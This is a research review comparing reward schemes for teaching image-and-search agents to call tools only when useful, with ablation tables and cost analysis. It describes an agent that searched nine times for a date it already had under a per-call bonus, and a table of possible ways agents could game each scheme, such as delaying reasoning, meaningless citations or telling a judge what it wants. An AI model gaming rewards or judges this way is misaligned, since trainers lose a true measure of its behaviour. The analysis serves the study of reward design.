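The penalty for repeats is small enough that trying again can be worthwhile. If a search fails, another search for the same fact has an expected value of 0.7*p* − 0.1, where *p* is its chance of success, so it increases the expected reward if *p* is above one in seven. A first search aimed at a needed fact earns 0.3 even if it finds nothing, which gives some credit for sensible exploration that Peng and colleagues' rule would penalize.

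Long and colleagues compared the full reward with two simpler ones on image questions, some of which also required web searches:

| Reward | Calls per question | Accuracy, search questions | Accuracy, visual questions | Average over all seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1.55 | 59.4% | 83.4% | 69.7% |
| Aim only, no reward for facts found and no charge for repeats | 5.36 | 34.6% | 83.4% | 55.5% |
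| Correct answers only | 3.11 | 58.0% | 85.1% | 69.6% |

All three versions were also rewarded for proper format, and the first two for correct answers. When the reward for aiming calls didn't depend on finding anything, the agent made more than three times as many calls and lost about 25 points on search questions. In one example, it had to find out when a game would be released on the Nintendo Switch. Its first search returned the date, but it searched for it eight more times before answering. The agent trained with the full reward searched only once.

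The rule for this version may have been looser than the formula implies. Its tool reward rose to about 1.6 during training, but the total can't exceed 1 if each aim is credited only once. If the version credited repeated calls, it was effectively a per-action bonus, which would explain the endless searching.

The comparison with the agent rewarded only for correct answers is less reliable, because that agent trained on about half as many examples. It used twice as many calls for the same overall accuracy, so the reward probably explains some of the reduction in calls. The effect of the penalty for repeated calls is clearer. Without it, 13.5% of calls repeated the aim of an earlier call, compared with 1.0% under the full reward. A judge considered 60.2% of calls both necessary and used without the penalty, and 78.8% with it.

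Long and colleagues also tested whether their final agent needed its tools. On MMSearch, a set of search questions, tools raised accuracy from 14.6% to 63.7%. On 500 questions about very large images, the agent made more than one call per question, but accuracy rose only from 75.8% to 78.4%, because the tools corrected 62 answers and spoiled 49. The agent hadn't practised zooming in training, so the reward can't explain its habit of zooming. But an agent that has learned to search selectively can evidently still use another tool when it isn't needed.

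### What the tests cost and where they can go wrong

Measuring what a call contributed takes more work than counting it, and each method depends on something that an agent could exploit:

| Method | What it tests | Extra work in training | What it relies on | A possible way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaTooler-V | Need, for each question | Sixteen attempts per question by a larger model, made once | Checkable answers | Extra calls wherever tools help |
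| Peng and colleagues | Need and use, for each call | Five scoring passes per call in correct attempts | Checkable answers and a neutral substitute for the result | Holding back reasoning until after the call |
| *Proof-of-Use* | Use, mainly through citations | One changed result per attempt, plus a judge | A judge model and examples from a stronger model | Valid but meaningless citations |
| Long and colleagues | Progress towards listed facts | A judge's verdicts on the calls | A list of facts and a judge model | Stating the right aim to please the judge |

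The scoring passes take less compute than you might expect, because the model only scores a given answer and doesn't write anything new. They made Peng and colleagues' training about 28% slower than ordinary training with an outcome reward, and they add no time after training. A penalty based on a model's judgment of whether the tool was necessary, like the one Yang and colleagues used, needs fewer passes but doesn't measure what the call changed.

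The entry on holding back reasoning describes a possibility that has not been observed. An agent that works out the answer before it looks gains little from the crop, so the test treats the crop as unneeded. If the agent looks first and reasons afterwards, the same crop appears more valuable. Peng and colleagues leave open whether an agent would adapt to the test in longer training.

Lists of facts have a different weakness, which is that they penalize a valid route through other facts, though different wording can still earn credit. The stronger model wrote 62% of Long and colleagues' lists by trimming successful attempts and the other 38% by filling in what was missing from failed ones. People agreed with 97% of the 100 judge decisions they checked, which suggests that an incomplete list is a bigger problem than an unreliable judge.

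These methods are all hard to apply to long reports. A random patch is a fair substitute for a crop, but a page of search results has no equally obvious substitute. Unrelated text, as in Proof-of-Use, may be so easy to recognise that an agent can react to it without reading closely. The support reward in Proof-of-Use could still work without an answer key because it compares the answer only with the cited evidence, but the judge's errors would carry over into the reward.

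### Checks that confirm the answer

A check that confirms what the agent already believes usually fails a test of whether it was needed. In one of Peng and colleagues' examples, the agent assigns a probability of 0.97 to the correct colour of a shovel, and the probability is still 0.97 after it zooms in. A random patch in place of the crop would have lowered the probability to 0.76, so the agent did use the crop, but it still receives a penalty of 0.05 for the call.

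That charge doesn't necessarily make checking unprofitable. Suppose a check corrects a wrong answer in a fraction *x* of attempts and otherwise changes nothing. Ignoring the bonus for a useful call, it increases the expected reward if

$$x > 0.05\,(1-x),$$

which means that it has to catch an error in about 5% of attempts. Checks that catch errors more often earn enough from the corrected answers to cover the charge. This depends on keeping the charge small in training, which ordinary GRPO doesn't do when every answer in a group is correct.

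Long and colleagues do use ordinary GRPO, which magnifies their penalties in the same way. Once their agent has found every fact on the list, any further call lowers the reward, including a second search to check a fact against another source. Under Proof-of-Use, by contrast, an agent that searches, finds nothing useful and admits it still receives full credit for the citation step. AdaTooler-V rewards or penalises a check according to whether tools helped on the question as a whole, regardless of what that check found.

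This kind of reward is most likely to eliminate checks for errors that are rare in training but more common afterwards. A second look at a clear photograph may almost never change the answer, so training would discourage it, even though the same habit could prevent mistakes on blurred or misleading ones. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty applies to confirmatory looks, and they didn't test whether such looks help when the images differ from those in training.
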